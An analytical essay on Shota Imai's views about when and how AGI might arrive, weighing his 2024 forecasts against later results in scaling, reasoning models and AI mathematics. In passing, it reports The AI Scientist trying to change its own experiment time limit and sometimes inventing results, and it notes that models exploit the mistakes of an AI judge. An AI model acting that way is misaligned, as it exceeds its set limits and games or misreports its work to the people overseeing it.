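# Shota Imai on when artificial general intelligence might arrive and how it could be reached

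## Who is Shota Imai, and what has he said about AGI in public?

Shota Imai (今井翔太) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher, born in Kanazawa in 1994. He specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He wrote a bestselling introduction to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and he runs a company called GenesisAI. Since 2024 he has spoken to two Japanese ministries and to parliament. Some of his public remarks concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

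### From competitive games to AI research

Imai gives the fullest account of his career at the start of his slides for *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* ("How Generative AI Will Change the World"), a lecture he gave at the finance ministry's Policy Research Institute on 25 June 2025. Before AI, he was a competitive gamer, ranked as high as seventh in the world in some games. He writes that playing at that level made him feel the limits of the human brain, which led him to AI.

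He did his doctoral research in Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo and received his doctorate in engineering in March 2024. According to the biography at the front of Matsuo's *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025) ("Latest Trends in AI and the Outlook for Its Ecosystem"), Matsuo has chaired the government's AI Strategy Council since 2023, headed the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and sat on the board of SoftBank Group since 2019. Matsuo's position may help explain why Imai was addressing a ministry panel five months after graduating, though by then Imai also had a popular book out.

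Imai researches reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. OpenAI (2022) used this method in training ChatGPT. It had people rank several of the model's answers and used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. The chatbot then learned to give answers that score well. Imai specialises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn at once, according to a poster that the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST, 2025) printed for one of his talks. Learning is harder in this setting because, as in team games, the best move for each system depends on what the others are doing, and the others keep changing.

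Imai has lectured on deep reinforcement learning at Matsuo's laboratory since 2020, and he worked on the Japanese translation of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. He says he has helped teach AI to more than 10,000 people. He founded GenesisAI in July 2024 and became a visiting professor at JAIST in 2025.

Imai's company and his speciality both bear on how to read his views about AGI. People who sell AI have reasons to talk it up, and Imai seems aware of this. In *生成AIの現在地と未来及び教育への影響* ("Where Generative AI Stands, Its Future and Its Effects on Education"), presented to an education ministry panel on generative AI in schools on 8 August 2024, Imai (2024) told the members that he was speaking as a researcher and not for his firm. By June 2025 he was presenting reinforcement learning, which he marked on the slides as his own field, as the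 last piece on the way to AGI. Researchers quite often conclude that the missing ingredient is the one they work on, though Imai may well be right, and he knows the material better than most people who hold opinions on it.

### AGI, foundation models and AI agents

AGI has no agreed definition, and the problem has grown as the term has spread. In *Scientific American* in September 2026, George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped since. Slides on the website of Japan's communications ministry (総務省), by a speaker named Inoue, show how wide the range is. Inoue gives three definitions:

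- the general one: AI that can handle a variety of tasks as a person does
- one that Inoue credits to OpenAI: AI that can produce about half of the value humanity now creates through economic activity
- Inoue's own: AI that can do most of the work an average employee can do on a computer

These definitions differ widely. A system that meets Inoue's definition does not need a body or scientific originality. It could, for example, keep a firm's accounts and draft its contracts. A system that produced half of the world's economic value would probably have to do physical work too, such as building and carrying things, or else be extraordinarily productive at computer work. Two forecasters who agree on everything about the technology could therefore give AGI dates many years apart. Neither the August 2024 slides nor the June 2025 slides define AGI, so it is worth asking which of these definitions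 Imai could mean whenever he uses the term.

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that set the standard in 2023, is an example. It can answer both medical and legal questions without a separate system for each. In his August 2024 slides, Imai said it could use nearly 30 languages and pass both the national medical licensing examination and the bar examination.

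An AI agent is such a model with tools and a goal, carrying out a task of many steps by itself. Imai drew the contrast bluntly in 2025. Generative AI on its own takes an instruction, pops something out, and is finished. An agent has generative AI at its core but also operates outside tools, and so it can get through more complicated work. One of his examples is Devin, a programming agent from the company Cognition. Someone types a request for a website into Slack, the workplace chat program, and Devin writes the code and puts the site online. (The word has an older and wider meaning in reinforcement learning, where an "agent" is anything that acts and learns from the result. The agents in Imai's doctoral field are mostly of that older kind.)

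### The book of January 2024

Imai's posts and talks from 2022 and 2023 have left almost nothing that can now be cited, so the record starts with his book.

SB Creative published *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* on 7 January 2024, two months before Imai received his doctorate. He used the same title for a conference talk that May and for the finance ministry lecture of June 2025, so the three are easy to confuse. Imai says the book has sold 100,000 copies and was the best-selling book at the University of Tokyo.

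Keita Takahashi of Nagoya University reviewed the book for Japan's main society of electronics and communications engineers. *生成AIとの付き合い方を考える* ("Thinking About How to Live with Generative AI"; Takahashi, 2025) describes it as a 256-page primer. Imai explains neural networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models) and diffusion models (the design behind many image generators) without difficult mathematics. He then draws on recent surveys to discuss the likely effects on programming, customer service, art and medicine, and ends with a view of humanity's future alongside generative AI. Takahashi praises the book as accurate and easy to read.

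The publisher described the book in stronger terms, writing in the blurb that Imai "makes bold predictions about the world drastically changing due to generative AI". Tadashi Shigeoka (2024), who read the book, quotes the blurb in *Reading Notes*, along with part of a conversation between Matsuo and Imai from the book. In that passage, the speaker says that the way to win strategy games is to find the winning pattern early, which usually means doing something extreme, and applies this to daily life. The remark would suit Imai, a former gamer, but Shigeoka does not name the speaker, and it could be Matsuo's.

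This reveals very little about Imai's views on AGI, and there is no basis for attributing an AGI date to him from the book. Neither Takahashi nor Shigeoka mentions AGI, the singularity (the idea that AI will at some point improve itself beyond human control or understanding) or a date for either. Imai's own later references to the book are about model size. In August 2024 he reused a figure from it to explain emergent abilities, meaning new skills that appear abruptly once a language model passes a certain size, and in June 2025 he cited it for the claim that AI improves predictably as developers make it bigger. So by early 2024 he was already telling a general audience that size brings new abilities, which is the main support for his later optimism.

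In the abstract for *生成AIで世界はこう変わる*, an invited talk at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference on 29 May 2024, Imai (2024) wrote that ChatGPT's appearance in 2022 had started a "generative AI boom" that ought to be called a fourth AI boom. Japanese writers usually count three earlier ones, the last of them driven by deep learning. Imai argued that the technology was moving so fast and reaching so widely that academics could not discuss it only among themselves. The talk was to cover harms and ethics as well as benefits.

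He also seems to have learned from ChatGPT that even a leading expert can predict AI progress too late. He told the education ministry panel that August that almost nobody asked in 2020 to predict AI three years ahead would have foreseen the boom. In the June 2025 slides, he says his own teacher, whom he calls only "M-sensei", had expected AI to understand language by about 2025, and he judges that ChatGPT had nearly achieved this in 2022.

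### The statements to officials, 2024 to 2025

The August 2024 slides are much firmer evidence than anything before them. They are Imai's own words, prepared for a government panel, and draw on research up to a stated cut-off of 1 August 2024. They are also fairly sober about what AI could not yet do. Imai says that models make things up, and that no complete cure is known and one may be impossible because of how language models work. He also says that models are weak at logic and arithmetic, though improving fast, and that robots struggle with skipping or using chopsticks.

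The term AGI does not appear in these slides, either as the English abbreviation or as the Japanese 汎用人工知能, but Imai did have something similar in mind. One of the three five-year forecasts he gave that day was that AI would surpass people in almost all white-collar abilities, which would more than satisfy Inoue's definition of AGI. In a part of the slides that he labelled as personal opinion, he went further and wrote that people cannot beat present or future AI at solving problems that already exist. He left people the work of finding problems worth solving and judging the value of what AI produces. He also thought that real experts would keep their standing whatever AI could do, as professional shogi players have.

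His advice to the panel was more conservative. He disagreed with the popular argument that schools should put AI skills ahead of traditional subjects, saying that people need solid knowledge of their own to use AI well.

By February 2025, Imai's public claims about AI had become stronger. The abstract on the JAIST poster for a talk on 14 February calls generative AI probably the greatest technological revolution in human history. It says the best systems have expert knowledge on a par with people who hold doctorates and can automate even software development and research. The conference abstract from nine months earlier said only that the technology had a very large influence on many fields. Some of the difference surely reflects the occasion, since a poster has to attract an audience. But the claims about doctorates and automated research are specific, and in August 2024 he was still describing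 both as future developments.

In April 2025 he appeared before the Diet, Japan's parliament, as an expert witness on what he calls the Rapidus bill. Rapidus is a Japanese company trying to manufacture next-generation chips. The Cabinet had approved the legislation on 7 February. Chiang and Li (2025), in *Japan approves Rapidus investment plan with tax incentives, new semiconductor bonds*, reported that the wider plan provided 10 trillion yen for semiconductors and AI over seven years, of which 4 trillion was for next-generation chip production, including Rapidus's. The evidence for Imai's appearance is a single line among the recent activities in his June 2025 slides. That line doesn't include what he told lawmakers, about AGI or anything else.

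Imai's lecture of 25 June 2025 has the most material of any item in the record, and its headings mention AGI. On one slide he asks when AGI will be built. Another, titled "The last piece towards AGI", is about reinforcement learning. In his closing outlook for 2025, Imai writes that as AI for scientific discovery and for physical movement grows larger, it will come closer to AGI and to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

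Imai fills much of these slides with other people's views, so they don't always show his own. The dates on the slide about when AGI will arrive are all forecasts by well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. Imai chose them, and he comments approvingly on some of the people he quotes elsewhere in the lecture, but quoting a forecast is weaker evidence of his own view than making one would be.

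It is hard to tell from two sets of slides why Imai used the word in 2025 but not in 2024. The difference in audience and advances in the technology probably both played a part. A panel on primary and secondary schools has less use for the term than an economic ministry does. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, also came out in September 2024, and Imai stressed its importance. His vocabulary changed more than the substance of his views, given what he was already predicting about white-collar work in August 2024.

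### Since then

The latest item is a conversation between Imai and the novelist Toh EnJoe, who wrote scripts for the television anime *The Ghost in the Shell*. Forbes JAPAN published it on 6 November 2026 as *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」*, and billed it as a first meeting between two fans of the series to discuss AI and creative writing. The June 2025 lecture therefore remains the most recent item in which Imai demonstrably discusses AGI by name.

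## How does he think AGI can be reached?

Imai's two sets of slides contain most of a plan for building AGI, though he has never laid one out in numbered steps. In this plan, developers train very large models on very large amounts of data. They then use reinforcement learning to make the models reason and plan, and give them more time to think about hard questions. With tools, the models become agents that can do most work on a computer, including some of the research that leads to better AI. Physical work takes longer. Imai added the reinforcement learning part between August 2024 and June 2025.

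### Scale

In August 2024, Imai told the education ministry that AI would overtake people at white-collar work, and he gave two reasons. One was the scaling law, which he took to mean that AI performs better with more data, a bigger model and more computation. The other was agents that combine a model with tools. He thought that larger models, better-worded instructions and outside tools were already reducing AI's weakness at logic. In his slides for the ministry, reinforcement learning appears only among his research interests and publications.

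Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the law by training language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and measuring the loss of each. Loss is a measure of prediction error. It is low if the model gave a high probability to whichever token, meaning a word or part of a word, actually came next. With enough data and training, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

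L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% drop. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which is like giving the correct next token a probability of 10%. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is about 1.93 and the probability 14%. The gains are dependable but get very expensive, since halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

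In June 2025 Imai told the finance ministry that progress in generative AI might depend simply on how much people can pay for data, computation and model size, and that difficult theory and clever algorithms might not matter. He also wrote that performance rises "infinitely".

That last word misdescribes the paper he cites. In its formula, error keeps falling as models grow and never reaches zero. But Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends "must eventually level off", because language is partly unpredictable and no model can be certain which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. They guessed that the law would break down at or before about a trillion parameters, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. They also warned that smooth changes in error can hide large changes in what a model can do, so we can't infer from a minimum error where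 ability stops improving.

"Infinitely" is also hard to reconcile with a later slide in the same lecture, where Imai says that training-time scaling is slowing. He makes the economic argument there that if extra spending on training buys less than it did, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published its methods, Japan has a chance to catch up. Under a power law, each extra yen does bring less improvement, so the two statements are compatible, but only if "infinitely" is dropped.

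Some evidence supported his claim of a slowdown when he made it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed figures that OpenAI released for its own models, measured on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the same data as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

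Part of the lull seems to have been a choice. The research group Epoch AI says in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had moved its effort to the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning happens. So Imai's premise was reasonable in June 2025 but out of date within a year.

### The last piece

By then Imai had also changed his mind about logic. He said generative AI had plenty of knowledge but could not solve problems that needed thought, and that scaling up training alone might not fix this. Developers had first used reinforcement learning to adjust a model's output, for instance to make its answers more ethical, but with o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 they had begun using it to improve the model's core ability. Imai thought this had produced reasoning and long-term planning, which other kinds of training had not, and might automate most human work.

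He backs this up with a quotation from David Silver, the Google DeepMind researcher who developed the Go program AlphaGo. Silver said at a reinforcement learning conference in August 2024 that developers had used up the good human data on the internet. He said the important question was whether there was a new scaling law, and his answer was reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is appealing because a system that learns by trial and reward makes new data for itself with every attempt. Silver gave the talk in the same month as Imai's education ministry presentation, and o1 came out a month later, so the case for Imai's new position emerged very soon after he had stated the old one.

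### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

Imai's slides don't explain how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but one of the models he cites has a public recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a large language model and, for a first version called R1-Zero, gave it no human examples of worked reasoning. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its working.
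2. A program marks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Answers also earn a reward for following the required layout.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
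4. An update to the parameters makes the positive-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

Imai highlights what DeepSeek-AI called an "aha moment". He describes the AI suddenly saying something like "wait, wait, I've got it!" and its thinking abruptly improving. In the paper's less dramatic example, the model is partway through an algebra problem when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait", announces an aha moment, and goes back over its steps. DeepSeek-AI found that the word "wait" suddenly became more common during training, and took this as a change in how the model reasoned. But the one jump in accuracy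 that they tie to a particular point in training came when they raised the maximum answer length.

The recipe needs answers that a program can check, and this limitation matters for AGI. R1-Zero, trained only on tasks of this kind, was limited at writing and at answering questions on general subjects. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI avoided using a second neural network as a judge, because models learn to exploit such judges' mistakes. A lot of office work has no answer key, so going from mathematics and code to "most human work" is a big step.

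### More time to think

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each question. Imai calls the second effect the inference-time scaling law and says it too improves performance "infinitely". R1-Zero is a small-scale example. Its accuracy on AIME questions rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when it answered each one several times and the most common answer was used.

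"Infinitely" is too strong here as well. OpenAI plotted its results against the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain required several times as much computation as the one before. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that keeping progress on trend this way requires the cost of each use to grow exponentially. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation because it provides little feedback. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token, whereas R1-Zero got one score for an answer that could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

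Imai's main example of this is o3, o1's successor. He told the finance ministry that it could solve "many" of a set of problems written by top-level mathematicians, which most people could never solve however long they took. His chart came from OpenAI's December 2024 announcement, and the problems appear to be FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of them, against about 2% for the previous best model. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it solved about 10%. Either result was a big advance, but "many" is generous for 25% and hard to defend for 10%, a result that came out two months before the lecture. Newer models have since scored much higher.

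Better evidence for Imai's view appeared in late 2026. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling law study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison he drew from this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores lower than o1 and o3, at 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which is close to what Imai had claimed 18 months earlier.

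### Agents, and AI that improves AI

Agents appear in both versions of Imai's argument, but their role changed. In August 2024 he presented them as a way to make up for a model's weaknesses by attaching tools to it. By June 2025 he listed them among the products of large-scale reinforcement learning, which had taught them to plan over many steps. He expected them to automate most work that people do entirely on computers.

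Imai thinks some of the remaining obstacles are outside the AI. Websites, PDF files and office procedures are designed for people, and agents get stuck where a procedure needs a human to step in. He wants companies to rebuild these things to suit AI. This may be slower than improving the models, since many organizations would have to change how they work.

The most ambitious part of his account is AI that improves AI. His example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It combines generative AI with evolutionary computation, a method that produces many variations on a solution, keeps the best and varies those again. Imai credits it with a new way of multiplying matrices and solutions to open mathematical problems. It also found improvements to Google's data centers, to the design of AI chips and to the training of generative AI. He concluded that AI was entering a loop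 in which its own discoveries make it better. (In the same lecture he quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects such a loop to end in an "intelligence explosion". Imai presents him as a credible witness but does not make that prediction himself.)

The loop is more visible now than it was then, although people still do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

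Researchers dispute how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the evaluator METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's faster research over the past year to AI, but he argues that the share drops below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic's researchers had. Outsiders will struggle to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

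### Why physical work is slower

Imai usually assumes that AI will arrive sooner than researchers expect. In June 2025 he named humanlike movement in real robots as one of the few exceptions.

He had given two possible reasons in August 2024. Robots might lack data, in which case large-scale training could solve the problem as it had for language, or today's neural networks might have the wrong structure for movement. He did not choose between them, but he pointed to groundwork on the first: Google's RT models for controlling robots, and Open X-Embodiment, a project that pools robot training data. In 2025 he added that people have built stairs and doors for human bodies, which forces engineers to make robots humanlike.

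His account of reinforcement learning suggests another reason, though he does not state it. R1-Zero could produce 512 answers in a round, and a program could mark them all. A robot learning to carry boxes has to move in real time and sometimes drops them. Simulators help only to the extent that they match the real world.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue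 and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions already within their reach but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

The DeepSeek recipe makes this plausible, because if all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, none is better than the others and the model has nothing to learn from. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training on prediction.

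There are decent replies. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small open models and limit their conclusion to current methods. They call for more reinforcement learning, including training in which agents interact with an environment over many turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for training that follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. Reliability also matters in its own right, because a model that finds the right answer once in 128 attempts is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt was right.

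The objection is weaker than it first appears. A "last piece" is added to the others, and Imai never said that reinforcement learning could replace a strong base model. The objection would be more serious if base models had stopped improving, because reinforcement learning would then have only a fixed amount of ability to build on. This was a real problem for his argument when he said that training-time scaling was slowing, but faster progress since February 2026 has eased it.

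### Is scaling enough?

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind one of Imai's examples of automated research, doubts that scaling is enough. When it announced a new research group in September, Sakana AI (2026) wrote that current systems still confidently state falsehoods, struggle in truly new situations and use a lot of energy. Brains learn continuously and need far less data than these systems. The company would be surprised if there were no major breakthroughs left to be made.

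This is a reason to look for other methods, but it does not identify anything that scaling cannot do. Sakana AI says the current approach might still reach AGI, but that it would want more efficient systems even then. Imai conceded in 2024 that it might be impossible to eliminate false statements from language models. Yann LeCun, one of the forecasters on Imai's AGI slide, doubts that today's language models are enough by themselves.

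Imai's suggestion that clever algorithms may not matter is less well supported. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement in AI, though he still considers computing power important. McCandlish and Kaplan led the study that Imai cites for the idea that scale is what counts. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had assumed.

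Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer Imai some support. They trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of only 3.7. But much of the improvement in data came from careful filtering, which takes skill as well as money. Patel and Han also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

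Imai's own lecture contains a good argument against his view that progress is mostly a matter of who can pay. He praises DeepSeek for matching o1 at very low cost, and he tells his audience that Japan can reach the front of AI development through its technology and ingenuity.

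## What did he forecast in August 2024, and was he right?

At the education ministry hearing on 8 August 2024, Imai made three forecasts about what AI would be able to do within about five years, which means by August 2029. In close translation from his slides, they are:

1. AI will surpass people in almost all white-collar abilities. The knowledge of large language models will reach the level of people with doctorates in every field.
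2. AI will become able to do a considerable part of physical work too.
3. Automated research will develop. Some institutions and projects will begin work on it, and a considerable part will become automatable in fields that need only digital space, such as computer science and mathematics.

Imai cautioned that it is hard to predict any science more than five years ahead, and that in a field moving as fast as AI, it is not really honest for a researcher to state such a prediction outright. He described the three forecasts as his personal view, inferred as far as possible from current research. *これまでの会議における主な御発表・御意見について* ("Main Presentations and Opinions at the Meetings So Far"), the education ministry's (MEXT's) summary of the panel's discussions, includes his account of what AI could already do and where it was weak, but omits the forecasts.

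Imai had stronger evidence for some of these forecasts than for others. He put the models of the day at undergraduate level in every field, with graduate-level reasoning in several, so doctorate-level knowledge was the next step. Google's AI had also just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For physical work, he could say only that researchers had begun preparing to train robots on a large scale and should produce "certain results" within five years, which is a much weaker claim than the forecast it was meant to support.

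### Two out of three in a month?

In June 2025, Imai told the finance ministry that two of the three forecasts had "almost" come true within about a month of the hearing, and he also reworded them.

| | August 2024 | June 2025 | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar work | AI surpasses people in almost all abilities, with doctorate-level knowledge in every field | AI reaches the level of people with doctorates | OpenAI's o1 almost achieved this on 12 September 2024 |
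| Physical work | AI can do a considerable part | (not restated) | "A little difficult", though 2024 brought considerable progress |
| Research | A considerable part becomes automatable in purely digital fields | Most of it becomes automatable in purely digital fields | Sakana AI's The AI Scientist almost achieved this on 14 August 2024 |

The new version of the first forecast is much easier to meet. Most white-collar work doesn't require a doctorate, and many people with doctorates would be bad at it. The new version of the third forecast is harder to meet, because "most" is a stronger claim than "a considerable part". Imai was probably just shortening his forecasts to fit a slide, and he cited the original document on the previous slide.

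His own lecture also undercuts the verdict on white-collar work. He listed automating most of a company's administrative and managerial work among the things AI agents would become able to do. It's odd that this was still in the future if AI had come close to surpassing people in almost all white-collar abilities the previous September.

I'm also less impressed by the speed than Imai was.

The AI Scientist must have been nearly finished when he spoke, and OpenAI was already developing o1. His August slides mention Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that was said to reason better and that press reports later linked to o1. A forecast that comes true in six days is closer to a description of existing work, so this episode is weaker evidence for Imai's general rule that AI arrives sooner than researchers expect.

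### Was o1 at doctorate level?

The claim about o1 rests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the hardest portion, GPQA Diamond. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% when its most common answer across 64 attempts was used. The version available to the public that day, o1-preview, scored 73.3% with one attempt. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, scored 50.6%.

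This was a large jump. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, told *Nature* he had been disappointed that chatbots had not improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half since GPT-4, but that o1 had changed that.

But much of o1's lead came from physics, where it scored 92.8%. It scored 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, both below the experts' overall average (though the experts may have found chemistry harder too). GPQA also covers only these three sciences, which is far from "every field". It has no questions on law, history or accounting, and it doesn't test whether a model can work on something for a week, notice that a question is badly posed, or find out what a client wants.

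OpenAI warned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD holder should be able to solve. It also found that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, and writing is a big part of office work. So o1 is decent evidence for the second sentence of Imai's first forecast, at least in the sciences, and very little evidence for the first.

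### What The AI Scientist automated

The AI Scientist is a program that directs a language model through a machine learning project from start to finish. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how it works:

1. People supply a small working experiment as a starting template. The model proposes ideas for changing it and searches a database of papers to discard those that are too close to existing work.
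2. A coding assistant edits the template and runs the experiments. If the code fails, it gets up to four more tries.
3. The model writes a paper from its notes and charts, section by section, and looks for references.
4. A separate AI reviewer scores the paper.

Each paper cost less than $15. Imai described this as automating most of the research process, which is fair if he meant the number of steps, but the papers were weak. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system turned 20 of its 52 ideas about language models into finished papers. The AI reviewer gave these an average score of about 4, where 6 means "weak accept". Lu and colleagues reported that the system sometimes implemented ideas wrongly, struggled to tell which of two numbers was larger and, on rare occasions, invented whole results. When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to change the limit. The researchers advised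 readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their content at face value.

Independent testers were harsher. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on making recommendation software use less energy. They gave it two ideas and it generated ten more. It classified all twelve as new, although several were well-known techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers.

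Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Even so, they called the system "a significant leap forward in research automation", because a paper cost only about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work. They used one dataset and one research topic, so the exact failure rate may differ in other uses. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that most digital research had nearly become automatable in August 2024. Imai told the finance ministry that a top AI conference had recently accepted an AI-generated paper, but one acceptance is better evidence of the best output than of the typical run.

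### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

His forecast about research has held up best, most clearly in mathematics. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that four AI systems together gave passing answers to seven. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. In October, OpenAI released 372 more results that solved or substantially advanced open problems. A single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

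On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) lists it among dozens of open problems that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved in the previous few months. In mid-2025, AI's headline achievement in mathematics had been gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

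Imai's original wording, "a considerable part", already looks right for mathematics, almost three years before his deadline. It also looks right for theoretical computer science, since OpenAI's results cover both fields. "Most" is still debatable, because mathematicians also choose problems, build theories and explain results to each other. The forecast is further from coming true for research on AI itself, since Anthropic says its models cannot yet design their successors unaided.

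The forecast about white-collar work is harder to score. Imai forecast what AI would be able to do, so slow adoption by companies would not make him wrong. AI now does much of the white-collar work of research mathematicians and programmers, including longer and longer software tasks. It probably has doctorate-level knowledge in every field, or nearly does. But "almost all" white-collar abilities is a much broader claim, and success in mathematics is weak evidence for it, because so much office work has no known correct answer to check against. The forecast could easily come true by August 2029, but it is too early to say it has.

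Physical work is the most doubtful of the three. In June 2025, Imai placed AI doing human physical labour in the late 2020s, so he had not abandoned his deadline. The mathematical results provide little evidence here, since robots can't practise as easily as programs can. Factory robots that repeat one movement shouldn't count, since they existed long before he made the forecast. A fair test would be whether robots can do much of the work of cleaners, movers and carers in buildings not adapted for robots.

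### Mutsumi Imai's objection

The first forecast drew a written objection within a month, in MEXT's *第2回までの議論についてのコメント* ("Comments on the Discussion up to the Second Meeting"). The document is unsigned, but the agenda for 3 September 2024 attributes it to "member Imai", and the only Imai on the panel's membership list is Mutsumi Imai, a cognitive scientist at Keio University. Shota Imai had spoken at the previous meeting as an outside expert.

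Mutsumi Imai argued that AI does not grasp the essence of a problem or discover problems for itself. She wrote that it cannot create new knowledge because it cannot work out what knowledge is relevant (the "frame problem") or connect distant fields through sudden insight. She accepted that AI might become faster and more accurate than people at solving problems set by others, which she thought took no creativity. But she noted that ChatGPT, even with GPT-4, still made mistakes when comparing a half with a third.

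Her slides for the same meeting give the theory behind this. She says that AI performs only statistical induction, which generalizes from observed cases to similar ones. People also use abduction, in which they explain what they see by supposing something they cannot see. Someone who watches objects fall can conclude by induction that the next one will fall too, but they will never observe gravity itself, so somebody had to propose it as an explanation.

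The point about fractions was reasonable in 2024 but is now badly out of date. The claim that AI cannot create knowledge is also wrong, at least in mathematics, because a proof of a statement that nobody could prove before is new knowledge by any ordinary standard. I think she wrongly assumed that solving a given problem takes no creativity.

 The Riemann hypothesis was a given problem for 167 years.

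These results do less to weaken her argument about abduction. Mathematicians prove things by deduction, so the results don't show that AI could look at falling objects and come up with the idea of gravity. Showing that would take comparable successes in the empirical sciences.

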